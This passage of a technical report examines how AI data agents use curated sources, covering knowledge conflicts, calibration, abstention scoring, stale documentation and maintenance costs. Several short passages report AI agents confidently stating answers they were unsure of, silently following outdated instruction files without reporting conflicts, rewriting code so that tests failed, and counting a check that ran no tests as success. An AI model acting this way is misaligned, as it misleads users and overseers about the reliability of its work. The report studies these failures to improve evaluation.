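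Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware*, tested the objection directly. They first established which facts each of four small models knew, then gave it right or wrong documents. They compared ordinary decoding, context-aware decoding and their own method, adaptive regime routing. Their method moves the scores towards memory if the model's top choice has a higher probability without the document, and towards the document otherwise. Accuracy for two of the models was:

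| | Only the document is right | Only memory is right | Both are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, ordinary | 59.5% | 4.5% | 64.8% |
| Llama-3-8B, context-aware | 21.8% | 0.8% | 21.3% |
| Llama-3-8B, adaptive | 75.0% | 33.3% | 76.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary | 89.5% | 1.0% | 86.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, context-aware | 25.8% | 0.3% | 36.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, adaptive | 85.8% | 15.8% | 88.3% |

The objection is correct, but these models already repeated most false documents under ordinary decoding, so they could not become much less resistant to them. Context-aware decoding did more damage when the document was right. Some of these failures were in the wording. Llama added unwanted sentences after the answer and Qwen cut "Alexander Fleming" to "Alexander", which both counted as wrong because the scoring required an exact match. Shi and colleagues found gains with the same strength setting on older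 models, so the method's effect seems to depend heavily on the model.

Adaptive routing relies on the model's confidence, which doesn't show whether its memory or the document is right. In the two-token example, the model is more confident without the text, so the method would keep "Canberra" but also the outdated "Two". For Qwen, the method gained 14.8 points when only memory was right and lost 3.8 when only the document was right. It therefore improves results overall only if the document is wrong in more than about 20% of such disagreements. A well-maintained source of private data should be wrong far less often than that.

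Steering has a similar weakness. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff* (2026), steering models towards the source improved accuracy when the source contained updated facts, but every method tested significantly reduced accuracy when the source was a distractor.

### Which methods a company can use

Most of these methods require access that users of commercial models don't have:

| Method | Access needed | Tested for resisting wrong sources |
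|---|---|---|
| Just Run Twice | Weights | Yes, when set to favour memory |
| Context-aware decoding | Scores of all possible next tokens | Yes, by Jiang and colleagues |
| Adaptive regime routing | Scores of all possible next tokens | Yes |
| ParamMute | Weights, with further training | No, the main tests reward following the source |
| Knowledgeable-R1 | Weights, with further training | Yes |
| TruthfulRAG | Probabilities of the likeliest tokens | No, the main tests assume that the source is right |

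Jiang and colleagues say their method can't run on services that return only text, such as GPT-4 and Claude. Liu and colleagues could use GPT-4o-mini because their measure of uncertainty needs only the probabilities of a few candidate tokens. With a text-only service, a company can still tell the model which source to follow, or use a written conflict check like the one Chen and colleagues tried on Gemini.

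These experiments mostly use short factual questions and small or older models, so it is unclear how much the methods would help a current agent that has to reason from a company's own definitions.

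## When the source has no answer: abstaining and marking doubt

The methods in the previous section are for choosing between an answer from the source and one from memory, but sometimes neither exists. At the invented company, for example, nobody has defined active users by country, and no model could have learned the number in training. An agent asked for that number should abstain, meaning that it declines to answer or says that it doesn't know.

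### Calibration

To abstain at the right times, an agent needs to estimate how likely its answer is to be correct. A model is calibrated if these estimates match how often it is right, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct.

*NOVA* (2026), a paper on the confidence of models that answer from retrieved text, uses two measures. Expected calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy. If an agent states 90% confidence in each of 100 answers and gets 70 right, the gap is 20 points. The other, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one.

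An agent's confidence needs to be calibrated and also to separate its right answers from its wrong ones. If the agent is right 80% of the time and reports 80% confidence in every answer, its calibration error is zero, but its confidence doesn't help decide which answers to withhold.

### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Some guessing begins in the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict the next token. It can learn spelling from patterns, but a stranger's birthday follows no pattern. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) shows that a model can make errors after this stage even if its training data contains none. For arbitrary facts like birthdays, the expected error rate is at least roughly the share of facts that appear only once in the data. If 20% of the birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays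 wrong.

Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know", but the usual tests discourage it. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. Guessing therefore never scores worse than abstaining, however unsure the model is. A random guess at a birthday, for example, has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point. Developers choose training data and methods partly by these scores, so they end up selecting models that guess.

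*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the argument, compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. o4-mini answers almost every question and gets more than three quarters of them wrong. GPT-5-mini often abstains and makes far fewer errors, but its accuracy is slightly lower.

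This shows that the incentive exists, but not how much of today's guessing it causes. A source of truth doesn't remove the incentive, because a model graded on accuracy still scores best by guessing when a search finds nothing conclusive. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the research, adds that some questions have no available answer, however well a model searches.

A company can create the same incentive in its own tests. If every test question has an answer in the warehouse, the agent never gains by abstaining, and the team won't learn how it handles questions that have none. The company should probably include some questions about undefined metrics, with "we have no definition for this" as the correct answer.

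### A scoring rule that makes abstaining worthwhile

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds some threshold *t*. A right answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. For a model whose chance of being right is *p*, the expected score from answering is

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

Multiplying by (1 − *t*) turns this into *p* − *t*, so answering pays only when *p* is greater than *t*. With *t* = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points:

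| Chance of being right | Expected score from answering | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.60 − 0.40 × 3 = −0.60 | Abstain |
| 75% | 0.75 − 0.25 × 3 = 0 | Either |
| 90% | 0.90 − 0.10 × 3 = +0.60 | Answer |

The 2025 paper prints a penalty of 2 for this threshold, but its formula gives 3, as does the 2026 version. The penalty is 1 at a threshold of 0.5 and 9 at a threshold of 0.9.

The right penalty depends on how much harm an error does, which the designer of a general benchmark can't know. A company can judge this better. If a wrong revenue figure in a board report does nine times as much harm as a right one does good, the agent should answer only when it is more than 90% sure.

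To see how scoring affects the choice of methods, Kalai and colleagues tested four models from 2025 on the 4,326 SimpleQA questions. They compared ordinary answers with a simple check in which the model answers twice, judges whether the two answers agree, and abstains if they don't. The net score subtracts a point for each wrong answer:

| | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, with check | Net score, ordinary | Net score, with check |
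|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 0.07 | 0.14 |

A developer would adopt the check for all four models if they penalised errors, but for none if they looked only at accuracy.

Even without the check, stating the penalty in the prompt raised GPT-5's net score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. But when the stated penalty was 3 or 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by abstaining on every question. An instruction such as "answer only if you are 90% sure" is therefore worth including, but a company shouldn't assume that the agent will meet the threshold.

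The scoring rule also does little about ambiguous questions. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of an error doesn't cover cases where a user asks about phones, means landlines and gets an answer about mobile phones. The figure of 1,312,000 active users in the invented example is an error of this type. The agent could be 99% sure that it counted the visitors correctly, and be right, even though the manager wanted a different count.

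### When retrieved text answers only part of the question

Retrieved text can look relevant without containing an answer. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied how this affects models. They call a text sufficient for a question if the information in it supports a plausible answer. For the question "What country does Ali live in?", the text "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient because there is also a Paris in Texas. It would be sufficient if it also said that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille.

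A text that supports several answers is sufficient only if it also shows which one the question calls for. The invented warehouse with three tables for active users is therefore insufficient until something marks the official one. This test can detect a missing answer but not a wrong one, because the definition doesn't require the text to be true. A table that the nightly job failed to update would still count as sufficient.

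The researchers labelled 115 pairs of questions and texts by hand. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given the definition and one worked example, assigned the same label in 93% of cases without seeing the correct answers. They then used it to label three larger question sets. In one set, whose questions require combining several facts, it labelled 55.4% of the texts insufficient.

Retrieval made all three of the large models they compared less likely to abstain:

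| | Abstained without retrieved text | Abstained with it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.1% | 52.0% |
| GPT-4o | 34.4% | 31.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 18.6% |

Some of this drop is desirable, since the text let the models answer more questions correctly. But when the text was insufficient, the models tended to give wrong answers more often than they abstained. Joren and colleagues suggest that having any text may make a model more confident. Gemini is the clearest case, because a model that abstains on every question makes no errors.

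Making the model abstain whenever the text is insufficient would throw away many correct answers. The large models still answered 35% to 62% of such questions correctly, because they knew the missing fact, guessed between two options or worked out what an ambiguous question meant. Joren and colleagues trained a small statistical model to predict wrong answers from the sufficiency label and the answering model's confidence. The user can then choose how many answers to withhold. At the strictest settings, this raised the accuracy of one model's remaining answers on one question set by more than 10% compared with using confidence alone. It made no difference for the same model on another question set.

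They also trained models on examples in which "I don't know" replaced the original answer. The trained models often answered more questions correctly, but they still gave wrong answers more often than they abstained.

All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, and there is less direct evidence on whether retrieval makes current models overconfident. In *NOVA*, a model's stated confidence must account for the uncertainty that retrieval adds. In Bronder's test, Claude Opus 5 often repeated a wrong record although it was free to decline. This fits the pattern Joren and colleagues found, but the test was too small and artificial to show how common the problem is.

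### How often recent models guess

Most published hallucination rates come from tests in which the model has nothing to look up. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate in the October 2026 edition of Artificial Analysis's AA-Omniscience, where wrong answers make up 4% of its responses that were not correct. This rate should be read alongside accuracy, because a model that never answered would score 0%. Argon is not among the top three by net score, so it probably abstains on some questions it could have answered.

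The earlier comparison of Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Carbon showed that a model can have more factual knowledge and still guess more often. Anthropic found a similar pattern in two of its own models. On factual questions without search, Claude Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5, gives more right answers and more wrong ones, and has a slightly lower net score.

A model can also be unsure more often than it is wrong. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a set of notes on Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, describes a deliberately hard test in 12 languages, based on Wikipedia articles that existed in only one language. The model answered 12.1% of the questions wrongly and expressed uncertainty on 55.2%.

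A model can be unsure of an answer and not say so. In tests of Claude Opus 5, Anthropic found "a surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently stated an answer it was unsure about. Better self-knowledge wouldn't fix these cases, because the model was already unsure.

Comparisons with and without search are rarer. HalluHard is a benchmark of 950 questions on law, research, medicine and programming, each with two follow-up questions. According to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often*, web search cut Claude Opus 4.5's hallucination rate from about 60% to 30%, the lowest of any model tested. GPT-5.2 Thinking's rate fell from 53.8% to 38.2%. Claude made more errors than GPT-5.2 without search but fewer with it, which is another reason not to choose an agent for a data warehouse by how well it answers from memory.

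These percentages aren't comparable with AA-Omniscience's hallucination rates, which leave out the questions a model got right. Both models date from late 2025, and newer ones may use search better. Still, these models made many errors on hard questions even with access to the web, which is not a curated source.

### Abstention built into the software

A compiled semantic layer makes an agent abstain without relying on the model's confidence. If an agent queries the layer for active users by country, which nobody has defined, the layer returns an error even if the model is 99% sure of its own method. This is useful because confidence is a poor guide when the model lacks a company's own definition.

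The drawback is that the layer also returns errors for questions the model could have answered. In the test by Ganz and Perigaud, the layer couldn't reach three questions. When the models wrote their own SQL for these, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right 70% of the time and GPT-5.3 Codex every time. If a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 3, Sonnet would have averaged 0.70 − 0.30 × 3 = −0.20 points per question, which is worse than the 0 points for an error message. For GPT-5.3 Codex, the error messages replaced three correct answers. As models get better at writing SQL, each gap in the layer's definitions therefore blocks more correct answers, and the company has more reason to fill it.

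If the agent is allowed to fall back on SQL it writes itself, as Anthropic's is, the user needs to know when a number didn't come from an official definition.

### A reviewer and a footer

Anthropic uses two checks on its data agent's answers. One is adversarial review, in which other Claude agents challenge every assumption behind a draft answer before the user sees it. In the invented example, a reviewer might ask why the query counts visitors who never logged in. In Anthropic's tests, the review raised accuracy by 6%, but answers used 32% more tokens and took 72% longer.

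If the 6% means percentage points, reviewing 100 answers corrects about six of them and uses as many extra tokens as 32 unreviewed answers, or about five answers' worth of tokens per correction. The extra tokens are easy to justify for a figure in a board report, but the wait is probably not worth it for a quick check during a meeting. Anthropic tried to speed up the review with a cheaper model, but lost most of the gain in accuracy and saved almost no time.

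A reviewer can catch a wrong filter or a suspicious assumption, but like the automatic checkers, it can't recover a definition that nobody has written down. If no document mentions the fraud team's list, the count from the login table will look fine to the reviewer too.

The other check is the provenance footer, the note on source, freshness and ownership at the end of each reply. It doesn't make the answer more accurate, but it helps the reader decide how far to trust it. For the two counts in the invented example, the footers might contain:

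| | 840,000 users | 1,312,000 users |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Semantic layer | Raw table |
| Data updated | Last night | Unknown |
| Owner | Growth data team | None listed |

The reply giving 1,312,000 users would look just as confident with the footer, but the sales manager would have a reason to check with someone before passing it on. The footer also has an advantage over asking the agent how sure it is, because anyone can check the stated source of the data against the query.

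But the footer can't show that the agent queried the semantic layer for visitors when the manager meant accounts. It would still show the most trusted kind of source, fresh data and a named owner, and a reader who has learned to rely on the footer may be less likely to question the number.

Anthropic still has no robust solution for plausible wrong answers that nobody questions. Besides the footer, it requires a person to approve anything meant for the company's leaders, and it runs daily tests that compare the agent's answers on each business area's most important metrics with the official dashboard. It also tracks how often people correct the agent, but that count misses errors nobody notices. The daily tests cover only numbers that already have an official dashboard, and people often turn to an agent for numbers that don't have one.

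## How sources go out of date or wrong, and how they are kept correct

In March 2026, Amazon disclosed that one of its engineers had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. The mistake led to one of several recent outages of the company's shopping website and app.

Amazon and the press disagree about how much AI had to do with the other outages. In its statement, Amazon says that the outages were unrelated, that only the wiki incident involved AI tools, and that none involved AI-written code. It blames the scale of the wiki incident on its own systems, which let a user error spread further than it should have. In *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, Roytburg (2026) describes four high-severity incidents in one week, including a six-hour outage that locked shoppers out of checkout. Citing the Financial Times, Roytburg adds that an internal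 document first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents going back months, but that the reference was gone by the time of the meeting.

Amazon also denies the headline claim of Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026), that it introduced new approval rules for engineers who use AI tools. NDTV, citing Business Insider, describes a 90-day "code safety reset" covering 335 critical systems, in which engineers need two reviews before they deploy a change. The denial and NDTV's report could both be true if the reset applies to all changes, whether or not AI was involved.

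None of this affects the wiki incident, which Amazon confirms. The AI tool's output went through an engineer before it affected the website, but the engineer presumably had no evidence against the wiki that the tool lacked.

### How fast a source decays

Anthropic found that its data agent's score on test questions fell from about 95% at launch to about 65% a month later, because the agent's instructions described a data model that changed every day. On average, about 1% of the answers that had been right went wrong each day.

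In response, the team moved the instructions into the same repository as the code that builds the tables. An engineer who changes a table now edits its description in the same proposed change, and an automatic check flags any change to a reporting table that doesn't also update the instructions. About 90% of changes to the data model now include a documentation change. Other checks flag changes that would break a dashboard or invalidate a documented metric.

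That is a high rate. *From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation* (2026) reports 41.5% for changes made by coding agents, and describes even that as high compared with how often people update code comments. But the 90% only shows that engineers edit the documents, and the edits could be wrong. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that a new line may record a real failure, duplicate an existing rule or preserve an obsolete workaround. Anthropic now puts the agent's overall accuracy at about 95% again, which is better evidence that the repair worked.

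Anthropic collects users' corrections to fix errors that get through, which only works if somebody notices the error. Every few hours, an agent searches the company's chat channels for phrases such as "that's the wrong table". It drafts a one-line fix to the relevant document and sends it to the owner of that business area. Once the owner accepts the fix, it reaches every program where people use the agent. The correction can also become a new test question.

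### One wrong definition or a thousand wrong guesses

Errors in a shared source are correlated, meaning that if one answer is wrong, the others probably are too. Suppose people at one company ask for last week's active users 1,000 times. The agent has no definition, so it works one out afresh for each query and has a 5% chance of getting it wrong. At a second company, all 1,000 queries use one shared definition, which has a 5% chance of being wrong. The average number of wrong answers is the same, but little else is:

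| | 1,000 separate guesses | One shared definition |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers on average | 50 | 50 |
| Likely outcomes | Almost always 30 to 70 wrong | None wrong (95% chance) or all 1,000 (5%) |
| Chance that a wrong answer conflicts with another answer picked at random | About 95% or more | 0% |
| Chance that checking 20 answers against an independent count reveals an error | 64% | 100% if the definition is wrong |
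| Corrections needed | About 50 | 1 |

Errors are easier to notice in everyday work when people use separate definitions, because two managers with different counts will ask why. If everyone shares a wrong definition, they all get the same wrong number, and their agreement looks like confirmation. A deliberate check against something outside the source is much better at finding the shared error, and one edit to the definition then corrects every later answer.

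The shared error probably does more harm, even though the average number of wrong answers is the same. It can last for months, and the same mistake appears in the budget, the hiring plan and the board report, so the errors can't cancel out.

Weak correlation is enough to cause much of this problem. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives the variance of the share of right answers, which is also the variance of the share of wrong ones:

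variance = *p*(1 − *p*)/*N* × (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*)

Here *p* is the chance that an answer is right, *N* the number of answers and *ρ* the average correlation between them. With *p* = 0.95 and *N* = 1,000, the standard deviation (typical spread) of the share of right answers is 0.7 percentage points for independent answers, 6.9 points for a correlation of 0.1, and 21.8 points for a fully shared definition. *Odds Law* (2026) similarly notes that 1,000 voters with a correlation of 0.1 are equivalent to about ten independent voters.

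Agents' guesses are also correlated when they have no shared source, so correlated errors are not a good reason to do without one. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Without a shared source, a company would also have no single place to correct these errors.

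Guesses are also wrong far more often. Anthropic's agent failed at least 79% of test questions without its instructions and about 5% with them. Even if every remaining error came from a shared entry, each would have to do about 16 times as much harm as a separate wrong guess to cancel out the gain.

Having more agents review an answer doesn't help if they all read the same wrong entry. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) notes that debate among agents cannot remove a failure caused by shared faulty evidence. A useful check on the active-user count would need to use different data, such as billing records.

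### What agents do with outdated text

Experiments suggest that agents rarely protect users from an outdated entry. Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *HoH*, compared monthly versions of Wikipedia to find facts that had changed, then wrote questions about them. They told the models the current date, showed them when each passage was last modified and asked them to prefer the latest information. Each model received three passages. One contained the current answer, and the others were either two irrelevant passages or one irrelevant and one outdated. In the remaining cases, the models said they were unsure:

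| | Right, no outdated passage | Wrong, no outdated passage | Right, one outdated passage | Wrong, one outdated passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93% | 4% | 81% | 14% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 89% | 5% | 67% | 19% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 77% | 4% | 54% | 20% |

An outdated entry can be worse than a missing one. The models often gave confident wrong answers when the search returned only outdated information, but they were more likely to admit they didn't know when it returned neither the current nor the outdated fact.

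Favouring recent documents in the search helped only partly. The chance of an outdated document appearing in the top five results fell from 88% to 50%, but the chance of a current one appearing also fell, from 87% to 70%.

These models date from 2024, but a newer one had the same weakness. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) collected 317 cases in which official guidance or rules had changed in medicine, law, software and platform policy. It counted only questions that a model answered correctly without any document. GPT-5.5 abandoned 74 of 83 correct medical answers after reading one outdated document.

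One outdated document overturned 30% of a Llama model's correct medical answers and 37% of a Qwen model's. When the researchers also told the models to follow the document if it conflicted with their prior knowledge, those shares rose to 66% and 75%. A company that tells its agent to take figures only from the governed source runs the same risk.

Ahmed and colleagues also tested whether dates help. They showed models the same guidance twice, changing only the supposed date of the question, so that the guidance was valid the first time and outdated the second. Dates alone had little effect. If the text stated when the guidance stopped applying, the larger Qwen model switched to the new answer in all 50 cases, and the larger Llama model did so in 47 or 50, depending on the format. Smaller models improved less. An entry should therefore include a line such as "valid until 31 May 2026", because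 an agent can't tell from the date of writing whether the entry still applies.

### Agents notice outdated instructions but leave them in place

Coding agents sometimes notice that an instruction file conflicts with the code and follow the outdated file anyway. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) tested agents on 40 small projects in which the instruction file asked for one convention and the existing code used another. Claude Code and Codex followed the file in 90.1% of their choices. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but usually still followed the file. Codex rewrote existing code to match the file in 20 of 80 runs, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those 20.

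Xu and Wu then added one sentence to the user's instructions, telling the agents to follow the existing code in such conflicts and to report each inconsistency. The share of choices that matched the code rose from 4.2% to 91.4%, and the agents reported conflicts in all 160 runs.

The file was always the outdated side in this experiment, but an agent can't normally know that. If a team had just decided to change its convention, the file would contain the new rule while the existing code still followed the old one, and the added sentence would lead the agent to ignore the team's decision. Asking the agent to report inconsistencies is useful in both situations.

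Without such a request, agents seldom help with maintenance. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (Mehtiyev, Tadesse et al., 2026) studied three real instructions that became wrong when developers moved files, and stayed wrong through 2, 13 and 4 later edits of the documents containing them. In 732 runs, two Claude models fixed bugs in the projects these instructions came from. The agent used an outdated path from its instructions in 133 runs, but mentioned the problem in its final reply in only 21 of those. No agent corrected the instructions or suggested that anyone should, though the agents had been asked only to fix the bug.

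With an outdated test command, Claude Sonnet 5.5 needed 7.8 tool calls on average instead of 5.8, though this comparison was exploratory. In 19 of 40 runs, its first check of the fix ran no tests, and the software reported the check as successful. The agents fixed the bug in nearly every run, so a test of the final result would have missed these problems.

### Errors in trusted reference data

A source can also be wrong from the start, even if experts made and reviewed it. In *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, Jin, Choi and colleagues (2026) checked the questions and official answers in two standard tests of writing database queries. They found errors in 52.8% of the examples in a subset of BIRD and in 62.8% of those they could check in Spider 2.0-Snow. In BIRD, for example, the official answer to a question about grades 1 to 12 also counts kindergarten.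 The rates include ambiguous questions, so not all of the official answers are plainly wrong.

Errors remained after review. The Spider team had corrected 45% of its examples in a first round of checks and 5% in a second, so the small number of corrections in the second round was not a reliable sign of quality. The errors also affected comparisons between systems. After Jin, Choi and colleagues corrected a sample of 100 BIRD questions, one agent's score rose from 62% to 81%, moving it from seventh place to first among 16.

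Other audits have found lower rates, partly because they looked for narrower kinds of error. *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (2025) estimates that at least 3.3% of Wikipedia's facts contradict something elsewhere in Wikipedia. In *Context Rot in AI-Assisted Software Development*, Treude and Baltes (2026) checked whether the functions, files and other code elements named in agents' instruction files still existed. Only 1.27% of the references were outdated, but 23.0% of the 356 projects had at least one outdated reference. These figures are rough, since only 32 of 50 flagged references were outdated when inspected, and the method missed references that developers had added after creating the file.

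Even when few entries are wrong, many sources can contain at least one error. The harm depends on which entry is wrong. An agent may waste one search on an obsolete function name, while a wrong definition of revenue affects every report that uses it.

### When agents write to the source

Many agents save notes for later use, so one agent's wrong answer can become a source for other agents. Suppose the agent in the invented company counts 1,312,000 active users from the events table and saves the figure in a shared note. The next week, another agent copies the figure from the note into a planning document. A third agent then finds that the note and the planning document agree, although both figures come from the same bad query.

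*MemDoctor* (2026) measures the first step of this process by inserting errors into an agent's memory. When the agent stored a distorted value, it later answered wrongly 45% of the time, compared with 2% without the distortion. It cited the corrupted record in 97% of the wrong answers, so most of them appeared to be supported by evidence.

Agents may not notice such errors later. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026) cites a test in which the best models recognised only about 55% of the memories that had become invalid. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) describes how an error can spread through an agent's stored records of its own work, but adds that errors don't inevitably multiply.

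The simplest protection is to keep agents' notes apart from the governed source until an owner approves them. Agents should also save the query behind a number so that someone can rerun it, and shouldn't treat earlier agents' notes as independent confirmation. *Your AI Agent Inherits Every Shortcut in Your Data Platform* (Sharma, 2026) likewise advises data teams to check what agents write back. People may also corrupt a source deliberately, so a company should limit who can change it and record every change.

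### What maintenance costs

Maintenance is a recurring cost that depends on how many entries there are and how often they change. If a source has *N* entries, a share *r* goes out of date each month and each correction takes *h* hours, the work is

*N* × *r* × *h* hours per month

If a source has 500 entries, 4% of them go out of date each month, and each correction takes 1.5 hours, then corrections take 30 hours a month for as long as the company uses the source. Doubling either the number of entries or their rate of change doubles the work.

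The share of entries that are wrong at any moment is roughly the share that go out of date each month multiplied by the average delay, in months, before they are corrected. At 4% a month, a three-month delay leaves about 12% of entries out of date, and a one-week delay about 1%. Anthropic's agent lost almost a third of its correct answers in a month, and at that pace even a one-week delay would leave about 7% of them wrong. Updating the description and the table in the same change helps because it reduces the delay to almost nothing.

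A company can also save work by keeping fewer entries. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends that each entry have an owner, a reason for existing, a problem it should prevent, an event that triggers a review and a condition for deleting it. Anthropic regularly removes instructions that newer models no longer need.

Deleting an outdated entry is a good substitute for correcting it only if the agent can find the information elsewhere. In the tests by Mehtiyev and colleagues, deleting the outdated line prevented most visits to the old location because agents could search the project for the new one. In *StateWise* (2026), however, the agent needed a particular stored record to finish its task. On one measure of performance, it scored 80.7% with the correct record and 45.3% with no record, only modestly better than with a wrong one.

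Three simple checks cover much of the remaining risk. Each entry can have a freshness date that shows when its owner last confirmed it and, if known, when it stops applying. Software can then list the entries due for review. It can also compare the names in a document with those in the code, as Treude and Baltes did, and flag any that are no longer in the code.

The second check is a set of test questions pinned to a snapshot, a fixed copy of the data. "How many active users did we have in the week ending 7 June 2026?" is a better test than "How many active users do we have?", because the right answer to the undated question changes every week. The dated question should always give the same number from the same copy, so if the agent's answer changes, the cause is probably a change to the model, the instructions or the query. But the test will keep passing if the company launches a product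 whose users the definition should now include, so somebody still has to review the definition.

The third is a named owner for every entry. The owner hears about product changes that no program can detect, and receives failed tests, review reminders and users' corrections. If an entry has no owner, nobody in particular receives these warnings, and the agent keeps using the entry.

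## How much accuracy comes from the model and how much from the data

Maintaining a curated source takes work every month, so a company will want to know how much accuracy the source adds and whether a better model would add as much. Several experiments have varied the source, the model or both, and their results differ widely.

### The chain as a product

An agent that relies on a source answers correctly if a current entry exists and the agent finds it, believes it and applies it correctly. The chance that all of this happens is a product of conditional probabilities:

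P(right) = P(exists) × P(found | exists) × P(believed | found) × P(applied | believed)

Each probability assumes that all the earlier steps succeeded. Suppose the agent in the invented company has the rates in the table below. Multiplying them gives an accuracy of 52%, and the last column shows what the accuracy would be if the company made one step perfect and left the others alone:

| Step | Rate now | Accuracy if only this step were perfect |
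|---|---|---|
| A current entry exists | 90% | 58% |
| The agent finds it | 70% | 75% |
| The agent believes it | 98% | 54% |
| The agent applies it correctly | 85% | 62% |

This company should work on search. Perfect belief would raise accuracy by only about 1 point. A complete set of entries would raise it by about 6, because the agent would still miss 30% of them. Raising a step's rate from *p* to *p*′ multiplies accuracy by *p*′/*p*, so an extra percentage point raises accuracy most at the step with the lowest rate.

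Some steps depend on both the model and the data. A missing definition is a data problem. Misapplying a definition is mostly a model problem, but a company can also prevent it by building the definition into a ready-made table. Finding an entry depends on both the index and the model that reads it.

The formula also leaves out answers that the agent gets right without an entry, by guessing or by working them out from the tables. With these included, the value of adding an entry is

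gain = P(right | entry) − P(right | no entry)

A more capable model applies a curated entry more reliably, which increases the accuracy gained from the entry, but it also does better without the entry, which reduces that gain. Which effect is larger should depend on whether the agent could have found or guessed the information anyway.

### Separating definitions from tools

Ye ran the most detailed experiment on this question, using the DABStep tasks. These tasks concern a payments company with 138,236 transactions and a table of fee rules whose column names don't explain how the rules work. For example, an empty field in a rule means the rule applies to every value. An agent that takes it to mean "unknown" leaves out some rules and gets a believable but wrong fee.

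Ye ran four models under four conditions:

- **Schema only.** The agent could inspect the tables and run queries, but had no documentation.
- **Manual.** The agent had the same tools, and its prompt contained the benchmark's own manual, which made the prompt about 24,000 characters long.
- **Contract.** The agent could look up one definition at a time in a data contract that Ye had written from the manual. A short prompt told it to do so before writing any SQL.
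- **Emptied contract.** The agent had the same tools, permitted tables and rules as in the contract condition, with nearly the same prompt, but a script had deleted every description and formula. When the agent looked something up, the tool replied that no documentation was available.

The emptied contract is the control. Without it, the contract's advantage could have come from better tools, a shorter list of tables or the instruction to look things up first. On the hard tasks, accuracy was:

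| | Schema only | Emptied contract | Manual | Contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 13.9% | 19.3% | 22.9% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 22.6% | 22.6% | 42.9% | 56.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22.9% | 38.0% | 23.8% | 68.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37.0% | 51.2% | 50.3% | 77.4% |

The empty tools added between 0 and 15 points to the schema-only score, and restoring the definitions added another 26 to 36. Ye concludes that the definitions account for most of the improvement, and advises companies to write them before building the lookup tools.

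For the two stronger models, that advice is only partly right. Pasting the manual into the prompt raised Sonnet 5's score by 0.9 points and GPT-5.6's by 13.3, while the empty tools raised those scores by 15.1 and 14.2. Definitions and tools together raised them by 45.5 and 40.4. A company that writes good definitions but pastes them all into one long prompt may therefore get only a small part of the benefit.

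The agents' SQL suggests why. Ye picked out 97 tasks that require the same six rules. GPT-5.6 included all six in its queries for 98% of these tasks with the contract and 4% with the manual. In a task outside this group, the agent had to calculate the average fee on a credit transaction of 50 euros. The right answer is 0.352294, but the agent with the manual gave 0.353053 because it left out the rules with an empty credit field, even though the manual explains what an empty field means. This 0.2% error would be very hard for a user to notice.

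However, the contract states that an empty list in some fields of the data means "applies to everything", and the manual never mentions this. Reversing this rule changes the answers to 87 of the 97 tasks. Part of the contract's lead over the manual therefore comes from Ye having settled an ambiguity in advance, and the experiment can't show how large that part is.

DABStep's organisers keep the answers secret, so Ye reconstructed 401 of the 450 from submissions that the official grader had marked correct. To check the reconstructed answers, Ye submitted two complete sets of GLM's answers to the official grader. On all 378 hard tasks, GLM scored 51.9% with the contract and 18.8% with the manual. Grading with the reconstructed answers had made these scores 5.7 and 3.0 points too high, which is small compared with the 33-point difference between the contract and the manual.

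### A better source against a better model

Taking the weakest and strongest of the four models, with and without the contract, gives a two-way comparison:

| | Schema only | Contract | Gain from the contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 13.9% | 55.1% | 41.2 points |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37.0% | 77.4% | 40.4 points |
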